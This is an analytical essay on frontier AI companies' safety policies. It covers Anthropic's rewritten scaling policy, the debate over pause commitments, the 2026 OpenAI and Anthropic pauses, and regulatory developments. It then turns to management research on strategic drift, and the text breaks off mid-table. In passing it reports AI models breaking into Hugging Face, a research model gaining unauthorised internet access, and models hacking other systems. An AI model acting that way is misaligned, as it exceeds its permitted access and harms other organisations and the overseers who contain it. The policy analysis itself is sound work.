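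If rivals follow a pause, the risk from their models falls too, by an amount *c* that the simple formula leaves out. Including it changes the break-even point to (*a* + *c*)/(*b* + *c*). With *c* at 3 points, the 40% in the first example rises to 62.5%. A company that counts only the risk from its own models will therefore be too reluctant to pause.

Whether a company should pause alone also depends on how long the pause would last. Suppose a company can fix its worst problem in six weeks. The fix lowers risk by 1 point, and the lost time adds only half a point even if no rival pauses. The company should then pause whatever its rivals do. It could still sensibly refuse a two-year pause, which would make it lose its position in the race.

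Marginal risk has a deeper problem when models are interchangeable. If three companies each have a model that would give a terrorist all the help needed to build a weapon, and one withdraws its model, the terrorist can use another. Each company can truthfully report that its marginal risk is zero, although together they have created the whole danger. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, to approve the Risk Report if the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. That makes the reasoning harder to use casually, but all three companies' boards could approve it, and each could be right about its own company's marginal risk.

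### Karnofsky's case against promising to pause

Karnofsky argues that some AI companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong picture of AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. An enforceable agreement would help everyone in that situation, and a company might hope to start one by promising to hold back.

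This doesn't quite establish Karnofsky's claim, because in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma each side also benefits from the other's restraint. To set AI apart, he would need to show that these companies would rather race than have everyone stop, even under an enforceable agreement. He may well be right, but his practical conclusion requires only the weaker point that a rival would take advantage of a pause. If so, Anthropic cannot count on its own pause to bring the rival along.

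Karnofsky had other reasons too. Anthropic expects to spend a long time in the zone of ambiguity, and a company that stopped there would have no convincing evidence to show anyone. He thought it would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thought that a company in the lead can argue for a general slowdown more credibly than one that has dropped out. He did not rule out a unilateral pause, but he doubted that anyone could write down in advance when it would be right, and he believed that the old promise put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments.

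Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic faces a collective action problem, but they worry that without the promise it is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also disagree with Karnofsky about how others would react to a pause, which they think would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act. A Risk Report that admitted the danger and then justified deployment would not have the same effect. They fear that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding Anthropic's new reports and public goals.

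Williams and Freund also suggest promises that Anthropic could keep whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. These would burden Anthropic little, so the argument about falling behind hardly applies to them, and it's hard to see why Anthropic left them out. Even so, Williams and Freund became more positive about the rewrite. They had never thought a pause likely, and they expected that Anthropic would otherwise have kept the promise on paper but avoided acting on it by arguing that its marginal risk was small.

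Mowshowitz objects mainly to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls that Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, had dismissed a critic by insisting that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic of the company, reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. People relied partly on such assurances when deciding whether to support Anthropic or work there.

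Mowshowitz also points out that the new policy lets Anthropic reach the threshold first, which the collective action argument tends to obscure. Under the 2024 clause, a rival had to have crossed the threshold already or be about to, so that Anthropic would add little risk by following. If Anthropic goes first, it can't justify doing so by pointing to an existing danger, and has to predict that a rival would soon have created the same danger.

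Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and that abandoning the promise at the last moment would have sent a worse signal. Mowshowitz agrees that an early announcement was better than a quiet breach. But the reply doesn't solve the problem of trust, which matters to Anthropic's own plan. The second scenario in Appendix A works only if competitors can believe each other's statements about safety, and a company that has withdrawn one prominent promise will find it harder to convince them that it will keep the next.

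### Can a forecast about rivals make itself true?

The formula treats *p* as a fact about other companies, but those companies also read Anthropic's policy and may respond to it. Suppose two developers each have a break-even point of 40%. If each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other would keep going, neither pauses, and both forecasts appear correct. If each had put the chance at 20%, both would have paused, and their forecasts would again have appeared correct. The danger is the same in both cases, but the pessimistic pair never learns that they could have had the better outcome, in which both pause.

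Mowshowitz warned in April that Anthropic's endorsement of this logic would make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and added in December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to race too. Amodei partly agrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), acknowledging that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

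Amodei believes that a leading company can also lead its rivals to improve. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competitors respond to Anthropic's example, which fits awkwardly with a policy that assumes they would ignore a pause, the most demanding example it could set. Amodei could answer that companies copy practices that help them recruit, and that stopping work doesn't. That is plausible, but rivals' response would then depend on how much they had to give up, so they might follow a short pause and ignore a long one.

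There is little evidence so far that Anthropic's pessimism spread. Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote their competitor clauses before Anthropic's rewrite, so the rewrite cannot have caused them. And OpenAI paused six months after Anthropic gave up its own promise to do so.

### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow its AI development because of a policy like Anthropic's. By the end of November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their work.

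OpenAI acted first, announcing on August 7 that Astra, which it was about to release, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI halted any work on Astra that did not meet its tighter security controls.

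On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both Astra and the July incident in which the company's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

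OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

Anthropic's measures became public on November 30, when Amodei published his second essay on slowing down. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of the company's next model. The pause on releases is separate and has no end date. Some news reports confused the two, including Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, which described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release.

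| Company | What it paused or limited | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra had reached the Critical threshold | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Still on hold on August 18 |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | September 20 to October 1 |
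| Anthropic, announced in November | General release of new frontier models | Its classifiers, which detect misuse, were not good enough for more capable models | Until they improve |
| Anthropic, announced in November | Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Not stated |
| Anthropic, announced in November | Pretraining of its next model | Better alignment and better protection against theft of the weights | At least six weeks, from November to January |

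OpenAI's August pause is the strongest evidence against Karnofsky's forecast. The company restricted work on Astra because the model seemed to have reached a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, which is how an if-then commitment should work. It did not wait for competitors to do the same, even though 刘 reported that investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. But the framework was not the only cause. OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, and OpenAI might have paused after that without any written policy. The September pause also followed a containment failure.

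Anthropic's pauses fit the forecast better in one respect, because none of the promises in its policy clearly required them. Amodei also said that no security incident caused the pretraining delay. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause but later chose to pause anyway, as Karnofsky had said it might. This supports his view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself. But it also weakens the claim that a company would be at too great a disadvantage if it paused while its rivals continued, at least when the pause is short.

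Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because US companies are so close together. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. But Karnofsky was mainly worried about a pause that might last years while Anthropic built defenses against the most capable states. No company has tried a pause that long. His forecast was too pessimistic about short pauses, and the events of 2026 don't test it for long ones.

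*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests that investors did not see the delay as a disaster, but one morning's share price is weak evidence, and it can't show whether rivals will gain ground by January. Anthropic also gave up more than time, since it had already moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

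Outsiders can't easily tell how real such pauses are. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the pause on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Skeptics of OpenAI's August pause suggested that companies could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. These suspicions may be unfair, but they make it harder for one pause to lead to another, because a rival has little reason to match a pause it can't verify.

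Mowshowitz promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. A six-week delay to one model probably doesn't meet that condition. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January, and a long extension would be a much better test of Mowshowitz's view.

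### What Amodei still rejects

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. In November he still considered stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever no longer believed that companies could build powerful AI safely.

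Amodei therefore accepts delays to particular models and wants the whole industry to slow down, but he won't take Anthropic out of the race on its own. For example, after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to help improve future models. Nolan reports that Amodei wants a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for the industry as a whole. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen it.

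## What developers assume governments will do

Amodei wants the AI industry to slow down together, and only governments can make every company do so. Developers also relied on governments in their first safety frameworks, though mostly without saying so. They expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. They then expected the results to persuade other companies and officials, and governments to require the safeguards that no company could manage alone.

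### The expected path from thresholds to regulation

Anthropic described this reasoning when it explained its February 2026 rewrite. It had seen capability thresholds as points where it could stop acting alone. If a model could help someone produce a biological weapon from start to finish, for example, Anthropic would protect its own model and use its test results to urge other companies and governments to act too. It thought it would need their help at the highest thresholds, because one company would struggle to stop a state from misusing its models.

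After a model crossed a threshold, the evidence had to be clear, it had to produce agreement, and the agreement had to lead to government action in time. Even if each step had a 70% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all three would be only about 34% (0.7³).

Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, hoped that voluntary practices would become the minimum for regulation if political will was strong, and thought they might be the best anyone could get if it was weak. He now thinks he was wrong about the timing. He had imagined a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance.

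Anthropic's own assessment in February 2026 was mixed.

| What Anthropic hoped for in 2023 | What it reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The policy would push its own staff to build safeguards | It did. Anthropic built better classifiers to block dangerous content, and found the ASL-3 protections feasible at reasonable cost |
| Other companies would adopt similar policies | OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so "within a few months" |
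| Voluntary standards would inform laws | They helped to inform early laws on transparency |
| Crossing thresholds would create agreement about the risks | This mostly failed, because it was unclear whether models had crossed them |
| Governments would help with the hardest safeguards | Government action had been slow |

Anthropic's account in the second row is slightly generous, since DeepMind's framework came eight months after its own. Overall, Anthropic got what it wanted where companies could act on their own or where a law mainly required them to publish information, but not where it had to convince others that a danger was real.

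### What the biology tests could not show

The quick tests in biology mainly measure how much a model knows. A model that fails them probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it can, because a novice with correct instructions may still fail in the laboratory.

Some invented figures show how lopsided such a test can be. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model would give dangerous help. A dangerous model passes the tests 99% of the time, but a harmless one also passes 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule:

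P(dangerous, given a pass) = (0.30 × 0.99) / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 35%

P(dangerous, given a fail) = (0.30 × 0.01) / (0.30 × 0.01 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 2%

If a model fails the tests, the risk is almost certainly low, but a pass raises the estimated chance that the risk is high only from 30% to 35%. The tests were therefore useful as long as models failed them. Once models began to pass, Anthropic was in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer argue that the risk was low but had no new argument that it was high.

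How to respond to a 35% chance of danger depends on who has to prove what. Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger protections unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and 35% is much too high for that. A government considering restrictions on a whole industry will probably want to know that the danger is more likely than not. The same evidence can therefore justify expensive safeguards inside a company but fail to persuade a government to act.

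Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution in May 2025, but later found that its own uncertainty gave it "a weak external case" for action by the rest of the industry. A wet-lab trial it supported might have strengthened the case, but those results were ambiguous too.

Karnofsky thinks METR's 2023 proposal overestimated how much the tests would reveal and how willing policymakers would be to assume AI is dangerous until proven safe. The two mistakes made each other worse. Ambiguous results would have been reason enough to regulate if governments had put the burden of proof on developers, and decisive results might have persuaded even reluctant governments.

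### What the frameworks achieved in law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now draw on the voluntary frameworks. Anthropic notes that all three have started to require leading developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund say SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, which they think cover broadly the same information as Anthropic's Risk Reports. The European code details what the EU's AI Act requires. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign.

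This is an achievement for an idea that was only a voluntary proposal in 2023, but it is much less than what the highest thresholds called for. Karnofsky wrote in February that no regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under defined conditions. The European code comes nearest. Companies that sign it agree to proceed only if they judge a model's systemic risks acceptable, but each company sets its own criteria.

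Karnofsky thinks the laws stop there because policymakers, in his experience, care enormously about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry down, so they find it much easier to require what developers already do. That fits the publication rules, because a dozen companies had already published frameworks. It also makes laws requiring the hardest safeguards less likely. If no company can build defenses against the strongest states by itself, none will ever show that such defenses are practical, and a legislature that waits for a demonstration will never require them.

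The new laws also leave Anthropic free to change most of its promises. The company addresses its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and still describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

### From a hopeful forecast to a pessimistic one

By February 2026 Anthropic no longer expected governments to act simply because models had improved, as its 2023 policy had assumed they would. It wrote that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that talk of safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level". It still thought effective government involvement was necessary and achievable, but now expected it to take a long time.

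Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy changed what happens if governments do nothing, because the company no longer promises to pause when it can't build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

Anthropic still says it would like governments to have outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. It would also like countries to try to harmonize their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. Karnofsky compares this approach to the way the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, where the company chooses its methods but has to make the case.

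For automated AI research, Anthropic recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Members of such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights, so an effective agreement between the United States and China could lower the level of security that Anthropic recommends. The implicit forecast is that countries that join an agreement will not break it by stealing each other's weights.

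Anthropic's pessimism about regulation predated the rewrite of its policy. Karnofsky began pushing for a new policy in February 2025, and when it came out he described the poor prospects for sufficient regulation as old news. So the previous policy had probably relied for some time on government help that Karnofsky, who led the revision, did not expect.

### The political change of autumn 2026

The political climate began to change within months. In an August opinion piece for Fortune (2026), an advocate for AI safety laws described negotiations in Congress over two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Lawmakers were also fighting over preemption, which would stop states from making their own AI laws.

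Lotz reports that outside Congress, executives, researchers and the wider public were also warning about where AI was heading, and that calls for new restrictions were growing. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January.

The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers, none of which specifies when a company should stop development. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an independent outsider check them too, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

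Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. It creates no new legal requirements, though it allows that governments might eventually write its measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he wants, who would have the same kind of access as employees. His comparison is generous, because an outside auditor can check a company's controls with far less access than an employee has.

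On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham also called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that such principles should come before a British AI law.

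| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Enacted state laws | Large developers must publish frameworks for catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is binding; companies choose whether to sign the code | Developers must assess and manage systemic risks |
| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary | Internal controls, internal and external checks, and board oversight |
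| White House National Policy Framework | Proposal | Would preempt state AI laws and create no new regulators |
| Amodei's principles for legislation | Proposal | Risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal for 2027 | International principles on human control |

The National Policy Framework was still a proposal in July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

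### Does the pessimistic forecast still hold?

Anthropic's February description of the political climate is out of date. Many people in Washington now take AI safety seriously, though they disagree about what to do. But no federal law yet requires the safeguards that Anthropic thinks companies can't provide alone, so its forecast has so far been right about the outcome that matters most for its policy. The new Congress could change that, but a bill would need either the signature of a president who wants companies to regulate themselves or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

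Accidents also seem to have had much of the political effect that the first frameworks expected thresholds to have, and that effect came only after something had gone wrong. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Mascellino points out that the accord's clause about models that hack into other systems followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Test results may have helped, since OpenAI had announced in August that Astra might have reached a Critical threshold. But a break-in is much easier to understand than a biology test score, and nobody has to argue about whether it happened.

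Anthropic has not changed its written commitments in response. Version 3.4 of its policy, from July, was still current on December 2. The four revisions since February mostly concerned the thresholds, outside review and what Risk Reports must cover or disclose. None added a promise that would take effect if governments acted. The company has taken voluntary steps, such as bringing in embedded evaluators, and Amodei says it hopes to "formalize" these over time.

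A new law could still affect the existing policy indirectly. Anthropic has promised to match careful competitors, but it can rarely get the evidence about their safety that this promise depends on. A law that required every leading developer to make a case for its safety to a regulator might supply that evidence. The promise would then apply without being reworded.

### Lobbying as evidence of what developers expect

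Williams and Freund think Anthropic should have lobbied harder for stronger rules, given its reasoning that no company can solve the problem alone and that existing regulation is too weak. They acknowledge that Anthropic had taken some steps and that the political environment was difficult.

Karnofsky had partly answered this when the policy came out. He accepted that regulators might not take Anthropic's recommendations seriously, since the company did not plan to follow them if other companies didn't. But he thought regulators might also conclude that they couldn't leave safety to the companies. He considered both conclusions mostly true, and thought it was better to send regulators true messages. He also hoped that companies would adopt more safety practices that didn't slow them down, and that governments could then require those practices.

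This is a good defense of Anthropic's candor, but it leaves open how hard the company should lobby. Pessimism about legislation is a weak excuse for holding back. A company that pauses can lose its lead if rivals carry on, whereas a law would slow them all down together. Lobbying for a law is therefore worthwhile even if it is unlikely to pass, as long as the lobbying improves its chances.

Anthropic's record since then is stronger. In 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a federal attempt to block state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law. In June 2026, he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his November essay, he argued that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go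 further in most areas. He added, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, that complying with AI laws should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they carelessly cause.

Amodei's outline of a federal law suggests that by November he was less pessimistic about government action than his company was in its policy. The evidence is weak, though, because a company can sensibly lobby for a law it doesn't expect to get.

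Others question the company's motives. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and points out that the company asking everyone to slow down is currently ahead. That objection applies more strongly to the accord than to a law that Congress writes and a regulator enforces. Karpf also notes that Altman and Musk responded favorably to Amodei's September essay, but that doesn't commit either of them to supporting a particular bill.

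Anthropic's policy requires little lobbying. In the 2024 version, the company promised to make a serious case to the US government for regulation if it lowered its safeguards because of a rival. It now says it will "strive" to advance its recommendations, partly through policy advocacy. It must report its efforts to encourage regulation only if it finds that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead.

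## Strategic drift: how organizations keep outdated assumptions

Anthropic was probably slow to give up a policy that relied on government help. Management researchers have studied similar delays in older industries, such as railroads, menswear and photography.

In strategic drift, an organization's strategy gradually stops fitting its surroundings because managers make only the changes that their existing assumptions allow. The term comes from Gerry Johnson, a professor at Britain's Cranfield School of Management. In *Rethinking incrementalism* (1988), he used a long-running study of how managers make strategy to reconsider why companies change in small steps. In *Managing Strategic Change* (1992), he explained the theory with examples from three companies.

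Johnson was arguing against logical incrementalism, a more flattering explanation in which managers deliberately take small steps to test ideas and win support, because they know they can't predict everything and have to compromise with one another. Johnson agreed that companies mostly change in small steps, but thought that managers' own accounts might be rationalizations. The same pattern would appear if managers kept applying what was familiar.

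### The paradigm

Johnson uses the term "paradigm" for the beliefs that an organization's members share and take for granted about the organization and the world it works in. Managers can share these beliefs and still disagree about many other things. Outsiders often see a paradigm more easily than insiders, who find it too obvious to mention.

Managers use the paradigm to interpret events and choose a response. This is usually helpful, because they get far more information than they can analyze, and the paradigm often reflects skills that made the company successful. But the same beliefs affect what managers accept as evidence. Johnson describes executives who dismiss a competitor's success or a change in buyers' behavior as an aberration, or who play down market research that casts doubt on their usual methods.

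One regional newspaper kept outdated assumptions even though the evidence against them was in its own accounts. It had long dominated its local market, but free newspapers and competitors from other areas were moving in. Its managers assumed their paid daily would always be around. Some younger managers suggested that the business's main purpose was to provide an effective place to advertise, since advertising brought in most of its money. Their colleagues set the idea aside because they believed "we are a newspaper".

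### How an organization protects its beliefs

Johnson thinks managers rarely drop a mistaken belief as soon as someone points it out, because the organization's daily life, which he calls the cultural web, is built around its paradigm. The best example is Foster Brothers, a British menswear retailer. *Leadership, Symbolic Action and Strategic Change* (Johnson, 1989) names the company, and the 1992 article describes it in more detail. The first two columns below come from the company's managers, who examined their own culture in the mid to late 1980s. The third is an interpretation.

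| Part of the web | At the retailer | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | Big buying deals of the past, and a "Mafia" that had forced outsiders out | Staff learned which skills mattered and what happened to dissenters |
| Routines | Long-established buying in the Far East, and outsiders who had to conform before anyone accepted them | New people learned the old approach before they could question it |
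| Power | An all-powerful chairman and experienced insiders | The people who had to approve a change had succeeded under the old strategy |
| Structure | Separate departments for buying and for running shops | Those who met customers had little say in what the company bought |
| Controls | Profit margins, tracked through rigid, long-established systems | Managers noticed high costs sooner than unappealing shops |
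| Symbols | A separate corridor and dining room for directors | Junior staff were constantly reminded of the hierarchy |

Challenging the paradigm therefore also means challenging somebody's position. If a company stops treating buying as its most important skill, its chief buyers lose their standing as its most important people. Johnson warns that people may for this reason respond to careful analysis politically rather than intellectually.

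### A menswear retailer tries to become fashionable

Foster Brothers did very well in the 1970s by selling cheap clothes to customers its managers called "the working lad". They believed that retailing was about buying, and that if the company bought large volumes at low cost, the shops only had to dispose of the stock. This worked while other menswear chains were struggling, but in the early 1980s competitors recovered and the company's profits fell sharply.

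The company had market research, but managers reinterpreted the reports to fit their assumptions about how to trade. Johnson doesn't quote the reports, so it is hard to judge how far managers stretched them. Judging by what the company did next, a manager who believed that retailing is about buying might have read a finding such as "customers want more fashionable shops" as "we should buy more fashionable clothes".

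Foster Brothers looked for fashionable clothes in British boutiques, had cheaper versions made in the Far East, moved them through its low-cost distribution system and tried to undercut its competitors. Managers could truthfully call this a new fashion strategy, but it still relied on buying cheaply and selling in volume. They had not asked what fashion customers expected, or changed the shops, the service or the basic quality of the clothes.

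Some managers later recognized the problem, but the controls, hierarchy and habits still discouraged anyone from acting on it. According to Johnson, what progress the company made came from a small group that opened visibly different shops under a separate organization. The group also required staff to wear the new clothes, which had more effect than reasoned argument.

### How small changes conceal the drift

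When performance declines, managers usually first apply the existing strategy more strictly, for instance by tightening cost controls. If that fails, they change the strategy in ways that fit the paradigm, as Foster Brothers did with fashion. They are unlikely to question the paradigm until these efforts have clearly failed.

Johnson expects a period of flux to follow, in which people in the organization agree that something is wrong but not on what to do. Performance may suffer further while they argue. Radical change may come after that, often with a new chief executive or other outsiders who are less attached to the old beliefs. *Achieving Successful Strategic Transformation*, an MIT Sloan Management Review account of Johnson's later research with two colleagues, reports that few companies anticipate new requirements and reorganize in time.

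Drift is hard to recognize during the long period of small changes because managers are changing things. Suppose customers' needs move five steps a year and the company moves three. After five years, the company is ten steps behind, but managers can easily refute anyone who says it never changes by pointing to 15 steps of progress.

Small changes may also raise profits for a year or two because they draw on what the company already does well, and managers then take the improvement as evidence that their approach was right. Falling profits are therefore a late warning. Sammut-Bonnici adds in the encyclopedia entry *Strategic Drift* that managers often respond by cutting costs, which can do further damage.

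A company can learn a great deal from small steps if its managers let the results change their minds, so the steps themselves are not the problem. A comparison of two railroads illustrates this.

### Two railroads that noticed the same competition

In *Cognitive Change, Strategic Action, and Organizational Renewal*, Barr, Stimpert and Huff (1992) studied why one company recovers from a decline and a similar one doesn't. They compared two railroads in the American Midwest, the Chicago and North Western and the Rock Island, which were about the same size, carried similar freight, and were losing business to trucks. The North Western survived, but the Rock Island sought bankruptcy protection in the mid-1970s and ceased to exist.

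The researchers collected all 50 annual shareholder letters that the two companies published from 1949 to 1973. They picked out each statement about cause and effect, such as "bad weather delayed shipments", and joined them into a map of what management seemed to believe. Two people coded the statements and agreed on about 93% of the items in a test.

The Rock Island's managers noticed the competition early, although Barr and colleagues had expected to find that they were slow to do so. In their 1950 letter, the managers expressed eight ideas about competition from trucks, airlines, barges and pipelines, but in seven of them they blamed government regulation. By 1954 they were describing the loss of traffic as temporary, and from 1957 to 1961 they no longer mentioned the threat of competition in their explanations.

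In its letters, the North Western also began by blaming outside forces. In 1951, half of the ideas on its map concerned weather, government or the economy, compared with 60% at the Rock Island. But in 1956, 73% concerned things that management could influence, such as productivity and costs. The company had also once expected higher freight rates to bring in more money, but by 1958 it argued that it needed lower rates to compete with trucks. The Rock Island didn't shift its explanations towards its own actions until 1964, eight years after the North Western.

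| Operating income as a share of revenue | North Western | Rock Island |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 2.3% | 16.0% |
| 1953 | 4.3% | 19.3% |
| 1956 | 1.3% | 12.0% |
| 1964 | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| 1967 | 0.5% | −6.3% |
| 1973 | 5.3% | −5.5% |

The Rock Island was by far the more profitable company when the study began, which may have made it easier for managers to believe the trouble would pass. By 1964 it had little money left and had put off so much maintenance that its property had badly deteriorated. Its new plan depended on merging with the Union Pacific, a stronger railroad, but the merger still hadn't happened when the study ended.

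The study identifies a failure to connect a change in the market with the company's own strategy. Managers can know about a threat for years and still think that somebody else must deal with it. Barr and Huff (1997) went on to examine six pharmaceutical companies in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, and again found that noticing a change does not determine when a company will respond.

The evidence has limits, some of which Barr and colleagues acknowledge. Public relations staff may have drafted some of the letters, and executives may have changed their minds before they told shareholders. The study also covers only two companies. The North Western's new beliefs did not make it consistently profitable, since its operating income was zero in 1960 and 1962.

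The companies may have changed their beliefs by changing their leaders, without the old managers learning anything. The North Western got a new chairman in 1956, a corporate lawyer with very little railroad experience, and the Rock Island got one from another railroad in 1964. At both companies, beliefs shifted in the year of the appointment. A new leader was not always enough, however. Only one of the Rock Island's three leadership changes during the study brought a major new strategy.

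### Polaroid and the profit in film

A company can also build the right technology and still keep the wrong idea of how to make money from it. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, studied Polaroid during photography's shift from film to digital. Earlier researchers had mostly explained such failures by how organizations learn, since companies most easily develop skills close to those they already have. Tripsas and Gavetti also examined the beliefs of Polaroid's managers.

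Polaroid's beliefs had served it well. From the late 1940s to the late 1970s, its sales grew by 23% a year and its profits by 17%, according to *Technology & Strategy*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Davies that draws on the study. Managers believed that large, long-term research projects produced great products, which created their own demand, so they saw little need for market research. They also believed in the "razor/blade" model, in which a company makes its money on the product that customers have to keep buying, which for Polaroid was film.

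In Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Gavetti looks back on the conflict between Polaroid's digital group and senior managers who held to the old model of profiting from film. Digital cameras use no film, so anyone who assumed that the profit had to come from film would see no way to make money from even a good one. Gavetti attributes Polaroid's failure more to beliefs than to missing capabilities.

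The study therefore isolates a belief about the business model. Polaroid's faith in research probably made it easier to invest in digital technology, but its faith in film, part of the same paradigm, made it harder to sell the resulting products.

A single case can't show how much the belief mattered compared with everything else. *The Polaroid Promise*, a historian's project based on archives and interviews with former employees, challenges the usual story that Polaroid went bankrupt in 2001 only because it failed to anticipate digital photography. The project doesn't rule out what Tripsas and Gavetti found, but a belief can delay a company's response without being the main reason it goes bankrupt.

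### Does success make people persist?

The Rock Island and Polaroid both did well before they got into trouble. *The Paradox of Success* (Audia, Locke and Smith, 2000) used company records and an experiment to test whether success itself makes people keep an outdated strategy.

The records covered 25 US airlines and 125 trucking companies. The government deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, which suddenly changed how both industries had to compete. The researchers compared each company's profit on sales with its industry's median in the five years before deregulation. They measured persistence by how little seven indicators of the company's strategy, such as marketing costs per mile or average length of haul, varied in the five years afterwards.

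In the experiment, 168 graduating university students ran a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds, each representing a year. The researchers randomly gave some students better initial advice than others, so that some did well and others poorly. For eight rounds, the best strategy included spending heavily on advertising and sales staff. Then the simulated government deregulated the market, growth slowed, and price cuts and alliances worked better.

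| | Airlines | Trucking companies | Students |
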